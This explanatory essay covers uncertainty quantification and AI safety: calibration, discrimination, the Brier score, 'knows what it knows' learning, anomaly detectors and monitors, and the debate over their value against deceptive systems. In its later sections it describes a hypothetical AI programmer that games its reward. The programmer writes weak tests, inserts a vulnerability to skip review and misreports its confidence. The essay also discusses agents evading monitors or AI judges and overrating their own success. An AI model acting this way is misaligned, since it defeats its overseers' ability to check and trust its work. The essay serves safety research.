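# What uncertainty quantification can contribute to AI safety and honesty

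## What it means for an AI system to know how sure it is

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Weather forecasters have done this routinely for decades, for example by announcing a 30% chance of rain where they might have said "dry". Researchers now apply it to machine learning, particularly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write with the same fluency whether the content is true or false.

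Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as systems that "know what they don't know." Such a system might be a chatbot that shows a confidence score beside each answer or a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in conditions it cannot handle. The phrase is loose, but researchers don't have to settle whether a machine has self-knowledge, because they measure how well its numerical confidence estimates match what turns out to be true.

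### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is the probability that its answer is right, either given in its output or computed from its behaviour or internal workings. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Rudner and Toner use the example of a system that reads eye scans. If it is calibrated, half of the retinas to which it assigns a 50% chance of disease are diseased. A doctor can use these probabilities to decide who needs further tests. A patient with a 30% chance of disease probably gets them and a patient with a 0.1% chance probably does not, although the system would class neither scan as diseased. A model is overconfident if its answers are right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

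To put one figure on this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, measure in each bin the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. The result is the calibration error:

Calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

A calibration error of zero is perfect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports errors of about 18 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and about 31 on unfamiliar ones. These were measured before any corrective training, with confidence drawn from several sampled answers per question. The higher error on unfamiliar questions illustrates the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets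 in use.

Calibration error doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose two models give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and differ only in their confidence. The flat model reports 60% every time, so its calibration error is zero, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The overconfident model never reports less than 91%.

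| Question | Answer | Flat model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 99% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 98% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 97% |
| 6 | wrong | 60% | 96% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 95% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 93% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 92% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 91% |
| Average confidence | | 60% | 95.8% |
| Calibration error (bins ten points wide) | | 0 | 0.36 |
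| Discrimination (AUROC) | | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The flat model has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling which four answers are wrong. The overconfident model is badly calibrated, and all four of its mistakes are confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with high confidence. It still ranks its answers well, because it tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

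That ranking ability, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and the overconfident model ranks 23 of them correctly, all except the pair formed by questions 6 and 7.

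Suppose an operator sends every answer below 97% to a human, a simple form of escalation (passing a decision to a human or another checker). With the overconfident model, the human reads five answers, catches all four mistakes and reviews one correct answer unnecessarily. With the flat model, the operator must check everything or nothing. The same cut-off could be used for abstention, where the system declines to answer because its confidence is too low. The overconfident model's scale is also easy to repair. If the operator treats 97% and above as certain and anything lower as 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers. Relabelling can't separate the flat model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

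Meteorologists have long known forecasts like the flat model's, which they call climatological. A climatological forecast of the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July is the distribution of past maximums for that date, regardless of this year's weather. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability widely. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting and found that a standard calibration check could not distinguish an ideal forecaster from a climatological one, or from two others with built-in biases. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

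A confidence estimator for a language model can score well on both calibration and AUROC by spotting hard questions, without checking the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that gave 50% to everything had a calibration error of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another estimator used only the question's difficulty, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. It still reached a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would pass for a good result in most papers.

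A low average calibration error can also hide poor calibration on some kinds of cases, or wrong answers given more confidence than right ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models in English and Portuguese, reports that one model had a calibration error of 0.045 over all its Portuguese cases but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Chance inflates calibration error somewhat in small groups, as the audit notes, but hardly by that much. A system in the same audit had an overall calibration error of only 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.905, so a wrong answer still received higher confidence than a right one roughly one time in ten.

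### The Brier score and why it rewards candour

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score that depends on both calibration and discrimination, and statisticians can split it into a part for each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. In the table, the flat model scores 0.24 and the overconfident model 0.35, so the flat model does better before the relabelling. After it, the overconfident model scores 0.08.

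The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: a way of scoring probabilities under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 90%, it can expect 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. False modesty costs something as well, since stating 50% gives 0.25. The general formula, for a stated probability p and a true probability q, is

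Expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first term is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, proves this result and uses it.

Many natural-looking scoring rules do not reward a model for stating its true confidence. If the penalty is the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.48 when the model states 60% but only 0.40 when it claims certainty, so the model scores better by exaggerating. Trading profit has a similar defect, according to *Foresight Arena*, because an agent can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, regardless of how good its forecasts are.

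Gneiting and Raftery write that proper scoring rules encourage a forecaster "to be honest". This incentive applies only to the probability the forecaster reports, and it works only if the score shapes the forecaster's behaviour. A badly informed forecaster still scores badly, even if it reports its beliefs faithfully. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), developers can use such a rule to push a model's confidence towards its real chance of being right.

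### Where the number comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give about 0.71. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compares this method with two others. One is to ask the same question repeatedly and take the share of the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give 70%. The other is to show the model its answer and ask for the probability that it is correct.

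Each of these measures can mislead. Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital but use different tokens, so some sampling methods group answers by meaning before counting them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that token probabilities may become less well calibrated when developers tune a model to human preferences, and that the confidence a tuned model states as a number can then be the better guide, although prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence.

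With access to a model's internals, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The probe learns which patterns go with right answers. Probing takes less compute than sampling, which typically requires 10 to 20 answers per question. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses a probe to estimate confidence from a single pass through the network. Finally, researchers can compare several models and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Rudner and Toner report that such ensembles often work well in practice, but that all the models may give the same wrong answer, creating a false impression of confidence. Repeated samples from one model have the same weakness.

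### Ignorance and chance

A forecaster may give a probability of 50% both that a fair coin will land heads and that one unfamiliar river is longer than another. An atlas would settle the question about the rivers, but no reference work would settle the coin toss. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic and uncertainty that belongs to the matter itself aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty limits how low a Brier score can go. On fair coin tosses, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across different sets of questions, since one set may be more predictable than another.

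*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's ignorance from two other conditions that look like it when questions are asked in ordinary language. A question may have several good answers. Asked to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", a well-informed model may split its samples between the two. Or the question may be too vague to answer, for example because it refers to "the war" without specifying which one. A single confidence score is not enough to choose the right response, because the model should look the fact up or abstain if it doesn't know, give any of the good answers if there are several, and ask what the user means if the question is vague.

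Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in each of these three versions and tried 16 confidence methods on five models. Their score runs from 0, where discarding the least confident answers works no better than discarding at random, to 1, where it works as well as possible. All 16 methods did worse when ignorance was not the only source of doubt. The score for stated confidence fell most, from 0.61 on questions with one right answer to 0.26 on questions with several. Much of the evidence for confidence methods comes from quiz-like questions with one right answer, so it may overstate how well they work.

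### Truthfulness, honesty and deception

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, but people are tempted to cite it as evidence of other things, such as a system's honesty. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) use the term "construct drift" for this kind of error, in which someone computes uncertainty about one thing and uses it to support a conclusion about another. Their cases come from the sciences, but the warning also applies to AI confidence scores.

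*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard vocabulary. It calls a system truthful if what it says matches the world, honest if what it says matches its own beliefs, and undeluded if its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty and truthfulness can easily diverge. Suppose a model has picked up the belief from its training text that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If it repeats this, it is honest but untruthful. If it denies the superstition only to please a sceptical user, it is truthful on that point but dishonest.

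Whether language models have beliefs is contested, and Evans and colleagues take no strong position. They suggest that a good method of ascribing beliefs to a system should predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined".

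Writers also disagree about how much honesty includes. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions that range from never asserting what one does not believe to broader ones that also include calibration and self-knowledge. The most useful definition here falls between these and is that honesty means saying what matches one's beliefs, including how sure one is. By this definition, a model that is internally 55% confident but writes "certainly" is dishonest, even if its answer is right. A well-calibrated model can still do this because, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes, calibration is a property of the internal probabilities and is not automatically conveyed to the user.

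A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student's guess on a hard exam question, because the model gives a plausible answer instead of admitting uncertainty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. Deception is broader than lying. It means leading someone into a false belief to serve some aim, which can be done with carefully selected true statements.

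### Safer, or only more dependable?

An instrument with known error bars is more dependable than one without them because its users can plan around its mistakes. AI researchers use "safety" to cover such mistakes, but also other harms, including those from deception. United Nations University, introducing a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists loss of control of AI systems as a possible result of AI deception. A system can deceive people without being mistaken about anything, so it is unclear whether good calibration makes a system safer or only more dependable.

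Researchers hold three main views on what uncertainty quantification can contribute to AI safety. Some argue that a system cannot be safe unless it can recognise when it does not know something. Others see confidence estimates as a reliability feature that is useful in a product but at worst gives false comfort. A third group would instead build uncertainty into an AI's goals and predictions, so that it affects the system's behaviour from the start.

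## The view that safe systems must know when they do not know, from 2016 to now

Some researchers argue that a safe system must recognise when it does not know something, because a warning gives people a chance to step in, and without one an error can look just like a correct answer. This view took shape in two research agendas of 2016, when most of the systems concerned labelled images or transcribed speech. Researchers later restated it for language models, and then for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

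### Two agendas from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. One of its five problems is distribution shift. Some of the researchers had seen this while building speech recognisers. Recognisers trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones, yet were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. The same fault could do more harm in other systems. A medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody passes the case to a doctor. An agent in charge of a power grid could wrongly conclude that a region was short of power and overload the grid.

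Amodei and colleagues also pointed to safety checks that rely on machine learning. If a robot uses a vision model to confirm that a route is clear, the check may fail in surroundings unlike those in the training data, with no sign that it has failed.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sets two targets for a model in new conditions. The model should often perform well, and it should know when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. A model can sometimes meet the second target even when it has no hope of meeting the first. If the new data look nothing like its training data, it may be unable to answer correctly, but it can still meet the second target by giving a high estimate of its own error rate.

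Estimating an error rate without the right answers requires assumptions, though, and some are risky. One family of methods assumes that the inputs change but their relation to the right answers stays the same. Nobody can test this assumption without the right answers for the new inputs, so if it is false, the system may fail without anyone noticing.

A system that detects the problem must also decide what to do about it. The natural response is to ask a human, but it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a system could fall back on a cautious policy or gather more information before committing to an action. For example, a robot that cannot make out a voice can move closer to the speaker, and one that is unsure about a chemical reaction can try it in a controlled setting.

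The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI, published the other agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) considered the technical challenge the same but called it inductive ambiguity identification. The task is to build systems that notice when their training data do not settle how to classify a new case, and then ask about it.

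Taylor and colleagues illustrate the idea with a well-known parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it performs very well. Researchers then find that all the Soviet tanks were in sunny photographs and all the American tanks in cloudy ones, so the network has learned to detect brightness. More test photographs of the same kind would not expose the fault. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier that seemed to recognise bugs on microscope slides was relying on the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day the slide was made. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and query the user about one. MIRI illustrated the idea with a cat detector that could answer "AMBIGUOUS" as well as true or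 false.

When MIRI announced the agenda, it listed this problem under the heading "Increasing safety by reducing autonomy". The safety comes from handing decisions back to people. Taylor and colleagues had in mind systems far more capable than any that then existed. These systems would have to learn from examples what people want, and recognise when the examples no longer showed whether an outcome was desirable.

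They also demanded a much stronger guarantee than most engineers do: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." For this reason they rejected conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one, for example, 95% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, that still allows about 50 misses, any one of which could be a disaster in their setting.

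Taylor and colleagues thought Bayesian methods were more promising. A Bayesian classifier considers a range of possible parameter settings, and its uncertainty increases when their predictions disagree. It could represent uncertainty about whether brightness matters, but only if it had a variable for brightness, and they thought that having the right variables was very difficult in practice. Interest in the approach has continued, including in a 2024 position paper by Papamarkou and colleagues on Bayesian deep learning in the age of large-scale AI.

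### "Knows what it knows" learning

For the kind of guarantee they wanted, Taylor and colleagues turned to a framework that was already eight years old. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a learner that may decline to answer but may not be wrong. It works as follows:

1. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how inputs determine outputs. One of them is true, but the learner does not know which.
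2. An adversary chooses an input, which need not resemble earlier ones.
3. The learner either answers or outputs "I don't know".
4. Any answer must be right to within a set margin. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a set limit.
5. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the correct output, sometimes with noise, and can learn from it.
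6. The total number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

The bound is essential, because otherwise a learner could meet the standard by declining every question.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is present and the peacemaker is absent. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who is who. A learner can keep a list of every pairing of instigator and peacemaker that fits the evidence, and answer only when all the pairings give the same prediction. With three patrons, Ada, Ben and Cleo, the list starts with six pairings.

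| Evening | Present | Pairings still possible | Learner's output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada, Ben | 6 | "I don't know" | fight |
| 2 | Ada, Ben, Cleo | 2 | no fight | no fight |
| 3 | Ada | 2 | "I don't know" | no fight |
| 4 | Ben | 1 | fight | fight |

There was a fight on the first evening, so the peacemaker was absent and must be Cleo. On the second evening the learner still doesn't know whether Ada or Ben is the instigator, but it can answer anyway because Cleo is present. The third evening rules out Ada as the instigator.

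Each "I don't know" rules out at least one pairing, so a learner that starts with six pairings can give that answer at most five times. Ten patrons make 90 pairings, so the limit is 89. A learner that only memorised the result for each group might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times.

Li and colleagues also show how a learner that guesses can stay wrong forever. An agent must find the lowest-cost of three routes without knowing in advance what each type of road costs. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a plausible formula to the costs it has seen. The formula predicts that the top route costs 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle one and never learns that the top route costs 12. A learner that kept track of what it knew would notice that its data do not determine the cost of one type of road on the top route, and would try that route.

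The framework appealed to safety researchers because it does not require new cases to resemble old ones. Most guarantees in machine learning do, so they would no longer hold if the Soviets learned about the tank classifier and started disguising their tanks. Spammers already adapt to spam filters in a similar way. If a learner had one hypothesis that the label depends on the type of tank and another that it depends on the photograph's brightness, the two would disagree about a bright photograph of an American tank, and the learner would ask for the correct label.

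Meeting this guarantee can require an enormous number of "I don't know" outputs. Suppose an action is safe only if every condition on some unknown list holds, and 40 conditions might be on the list. A learner that guesses "unsafe" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to output "I don't know" on the order of a million times, because the number grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Noise also increases the number. Learning a biased coin's chance of heads to within five percentage points, with 99% reliability, takes about 1,060 "I don't know" outputs by Li and colleagues' formula.

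The accuracy guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be in the set. Suppose fights in the bar really break out on the nights of football matches, and the first evening was one. The learner would still conclude that Cleo is the peacemaker. On the next match night, with all three present, it would confidently predict no fight and be wrong. The bound on "I don't know" outputs would still hold, but the answers would no longer be reliable. Taylor and colleagues regarded this as a serious obstacle and noted that efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, not for anything as complex as a neural network. The framework therefore shows that "know when you don't know" can be an exact requirement that simple learners meet, but it does not show that a large model can meet it.

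### Alarms and dials

By 2021, language models were large enough to worry researchers who had mostly studied image classifiers. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) treated uncertainty as part of "monitoring", one of their four problems, and discussed it from the point of view of the system's operators. They compared operators to the staff of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, who avoid most catastrophes by watching closely for early signs of trouble.

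One tool for this is an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual inputs or behaviour. It does not need a description of the danger in advance, so it could catch hazards that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted detectors to warn operators, refer odd cases to a human and trigger a fail-safe, a cautious mode of operation that takes over automatically. They also expected detectors to help against people who misuse AI, who have an incentive to try new methods that filters for known misuse would miss.

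A detector is useful only if it raises few false alarms, because operators stop responding to constant alarms. Suppose a company screens a million requests a day, ten of them dangerous. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms for nine real ones. Detectors at the time were far from good enough. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, those for large images could not even reliably recognise random noise as unusual.

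Calibration was also meant to help human monitors decide when to trust a system and when to override it. If they can't tell, they may defer to it too much. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for calibrated confidence on data unlike the training data, which they considered the greater challenge. They also asked for language models to attach probabilities to whole paragraphs and to give conditional probabilities, for example that one event has a 60% chance if another occurs and a 25% chance if it doesn't.

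Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in a series of posts on what they call pragmatic AI safety, restated these proposals for readers concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They compare a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are inaccurate, the staff learn to ignore them, even when they show a real danger. An overconfident model could therefore make a plant, or an AI company, less safe even if its operators never act on a false reading. By the same argument, the model's confidence must also be easy to understand, because operators ignore dials they cannot read.

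Calibration also makes automatic fail-safes possible. An engineer might program a system to shut down when the estimated chance of a leak exceeds 1%, but that rule works as intended only if the estimates are accurate. The same holds when engineers combine models that take each other's probabilities as input.

Woodside and Hendrycks hoped for even more from anomaly detection, which they rated as more important than calibrated confidence. They proposed tripwires that would expose a misaligned system (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before it could do much damage. A detector could also block any unprecedented action, which would make an agent conservative by design. Anomaly detection could also be used against proxy gaming, where a system scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues had already listed this use.

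*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) took up the idea in experiments on a range of simulated environments with flawed rewards. In several of them, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly. The paper proposes anomaly detection to catch such changes, and suggests that developers could also prevent them by including the detector in the training objective. Training would then push the agent towards behaviour that the detector misses, so the detector would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

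### Language models and agents

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the general public could see the problem. In a 2024 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner describe a conversation in which the chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish and then went back to the falcon. They also make perhaps the boldest claim for uncertainty as a safety tool, which is that a system that recognised its limits could be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. They add that language models especially need this ability, because people use them in so many settings that the models are bound to meet unfamiliar ones.

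The claim that such a system would be harmless is plausible for a chatbot that declines to name a marine mammal, but less so for a car that sounds an alarm at full speed, because someone still has to take over in time. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"* makes the more cautious claim that good uncertainty estimates can reduce overreliance on AI and the chance of harmful actions in unusual circumstances. It also calls existing methods imperfect. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) reports that even the best language models misjudge their own competence in more than one in five cases.

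An agent has to express "I don't know" as an action, such as asking for help, doing nothing or giving up the task. This matters because an agent's mistakes can be irreversible, and many learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trying everything. In 2025 Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell published an algorithm that asks a mentor for help to avoid catastrophic errors. They proved that, over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks falls to zero. The result resembles "knows what it knows" learning, with a bound on how often the system has to ask. It covers settings in which a mistake cannot be undone, but the proof applies to an idealised learner.

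There is also some evidence from language models. Plaut and colleagues found that agents built on them tend to continue a task even when it is dangerous. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt saying that the agent could quit, and should do so if it could not rule out negative consequences, safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. To follow this instruction, an agent only needs to notice that it cannot rule out harm and then stop, which doesn't require a precise confidence score.

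The developers and public bodies that now work on catastrophic risk ask for some of the same tools, but they are mainly uncertain about the model itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes anomaly detection in its list of recommended research directions because developers may not know in advance what dangerous failures look like. It gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. A monitor trained on typical misuse may miss a rare jailbreak, but an anomaly detector could flag it as unusual, and a person could then label it and use it to improve the monitor.

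More ambitiously, Anthropic suggests looking for inputs on which a strong model's behaviour would surprise a weaker one. It also asks for ways to tell whether a model is being honest when nobody can judge whether its answer is right. No heading in the list mentions calibration or uncertainty, although Anthropic describes the list as only a sample.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives uncertainty more prominence. Its *Probabilistic Methods* calls for ways to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary tests, because an AI system trying to evade human supervision might misbehave only in the few cases where supervision is sure to fail. AISI also wants research on systems that explicitly track their uncertainty, so that people could ask what the system believes instead of what a human would say. It proposes having models reason in numbered claims with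 defined terms, which people and software could check more easily than ordinary prose.

### The argument, and the premises its critics deny

These agendas differ in many ways, but the argument they share can be set out in five premises:

1. AI systems in use will meet situations for which their training did not prepare them.
2. Much of the serious harm that AI systems could do would come from errors they make in such situations without recognising them.
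3. A system, or a monitor attached to it, can recognise these situations reliably.
4. It still gives a warning when its training or its goals push against doing so.
5. People or fail-safes can respond to the warning in time, and warnings are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

If all five hold, making AI systems better at recognising and reporting their uncertainty makes them safer.

Few people dispute that systems will meet unfamiliar situations. Developers can train on more varied data, but the world keeps changing, and they cannot expect a model to respond correctly when its training data fit several different responses. For example, more sunny and cloudy photographs would fix the tank classifier, but developers would first have to realize that the weather mattered.

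The premise that much serious harm comes from unrecognised errors is more disputed. Critics who worry mainly about deception point out that a system with bad goals could do harm in a situation it understands perfectly. Woodside and Hendrycks themselves list a version of this objection, that anomaly detection might catch an AI's deception but would not make honesty one of its goals. Several systems that are each safe on their own can also cause harm together.

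One reply is that misalignment is itself a failure to cope with new conditions, since a system that behaves well under supervision and badly outside it has encountered a change in its situation. This argument supports anomaly detection and the estimation of rare behaviour much better than it supports calibrated confidence, because the system may be entirely certain about what it is doing. Its developers would be uncertain about its behaviour, and they would have to detect the change from outside.

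Systems have had mixed success so far at recognising unfamiliar situations. In one set of video-game experiments by Plaut and colleagues, sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule that the agent ask for help after being stuck for a while. Supporters could fairly answer that an imperfect detector still prevents some accidents, as long as people don't trust it too much.

The objection that a system may be under pressure not to give a warning is harder to dismiss. A misaligned agent could misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. The same could happen without any plan by the agent if training rewards behaviour that a detector misses. Anthropic similarly warns that when one AI monitors another, the monitor's failures may be concentrated in the cases where the monitored system misbehaves. A low average error rate would then be weak evidence of safety. Some supporters accept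 that an agent's reports about itself are no defence once it is misaligned. They want training to instil caution from the start, so that the agent is unsure of its true objective and has a reason to ask.

Finally, a warning may come too late. Woodside and Hendrycks record the objection that detecting a rogue system does no good if nobody can stop it by then, and they themselves insist that a useful detector must give substantial lead time. People may also be too slow or too few to answer every request for help. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an agent might need to take exploratory actions too often, or too fast, for humans to check. It would have to judge which actions were risky enough to ask about, and find something safe to do while it waited for an answer.

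## The view that confidence estimates are a reliability feature, or a false comfort

Some people who worry about AI see little safety value in confidence estimates, because they expect the worst harm to come from systems that understand exactly what they are doing. In their view, estimating how likely a system is to be mistaken makes a product more reliable but doesn't address the main danger. Other critics, who work on uncertainty quantification themselves, argue that the popular methods don't measure the chance of error at all, so a reassuring score may be worse than none.

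### Harm that a system causes knowingly

Google DeepMind's safety plan makes a detailed case that confidence estimates are a reliability feature. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) deal only with harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They call it misalignment when an AI system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system did not know. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. A very similar accident was one of the central concerns of Amodei and colleagues in 2016, but Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan.

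Shah and colleagues argue that testing and other routine precautions already stop nearly all human mistakes from growing into catastrophes, and should work about as well for AI mistakes because no adversary is trying to get round them. Defences that can stop a deliberate attacker should also stop an accident. And since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, a major part of the remedy is to make systems more capable, which many people are already trying to do. Shah and colleagues do recognise two settings where a mistake could be disastrous. An AI scientist might develop a dangerous technology without realising it, and military competition might push AI into decisions with extreme stakes.

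An AI system can give well-calibrated confidence estimates while hiding serious harm. In one scenario, developers reward an AI programmer for the number of its code changes that go live, and it learns to pursue that number instead of good code. It writes weak tests that its code easily passes. Once the developers trust it with more access, it adds a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. If they ask how likely each change is to pass the tests, it could answer 98% and be right 98% of the time. Its estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but the developers would still know nothing about the vulnerability. They could instead ask how likely the code is to be what they want, but a system that is hiding something has a reason to misreport that.

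Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped write MIRI's 2016 agenda, now gives reliability little weight. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book about the danger of superhuman AI. In *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page of the book's online supplement, they write that fixing hallucinations "would be quite lucrative" and that many people are working on it. How hard the fix is "doesn't matter much to our argument either way", because they expect someone to build more reliable systems eventually. The commercial incentive may be weaker than this suggests. An executive at the software marketplace G2 told Axios, "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption" (*Why AI is still making things up*, 2025).

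### Replies to the argument from intent

The argument depends on a clear distinction between not knowing and knowingly misleading, and hallucinations make that distinction hard to draw. Shah and colleagues define knowledge so broadly that a system counts as knowing something if researchers could read it from the system's activations with a probe, even if the system cannot put it into words. By that standard, a chatbot that invents a court case while its activations indicate that the case is doubtful is misaligned, and a probe for doubt would detect the misalignment.

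Yudkowsky and Soares also call hallucinations "both a limitation and a misalignment". A language model learns to write like real lawyers, whose briefs cite cases and almost never contain the words "I don't know the precedent". A brief with invented cases is therefore closer to the training text than an honest one, although the honest one is more useful to the client. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He stopped calling such answers lies, because a model that guesses a name like "John Smith" isn't hiding a better answer, but giving its best guess even though it knows the guess is probably wrong. He considers this "a story about alignment", because the model has learned what earns reward in training.

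These replies show that some confident errors are a mild form of the problem that worries the sceptics. They don't help with the AI programmer, which has no uncertainty to detect.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) questions whether very capable systems would fail in such a purposeful way at all. It splits a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it picks the same wrong option every time it meets a multiple-choice question, and high variance if it picks a different option each time. Failures from bias would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, while failures from variance would look like industrial accidents. In a synthetic test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. If real systems followed the same pattern, accidents would deserve more attention than Shah and colleagues give them. But a synthetic environment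 is weak evidence about real systems, and the share of errors that are erratic is a poor guide to which errors do the most damage.

A stronger reply comes from DeepMind's own plan. Shah and colleagues want an AI "judge" to check the main system's actions, both in training and in use. The judge will often be weaker and cheaper to run than the system it checks, so it must recognise when it cannot tell whether an action is acceptable and pass the case to a better checker. They write that robust training and monitoring may even "require" models that maintain uncertainty. This approach does not depend on what a dangerous system reports about itself. They acknowledge, however, that the main system may detect the judge and change its behaviour to get past it.

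An agent's opinion of its own work is a poor substitute for an independent judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on Google's Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success after finishing their tasks, but succeeded 22% of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best calibration, but they remained overconfident. The paper warns against "naive reliance" on these estimates but still calls them a critical target for safety research.

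### Do the popular methods measure the chance of error?

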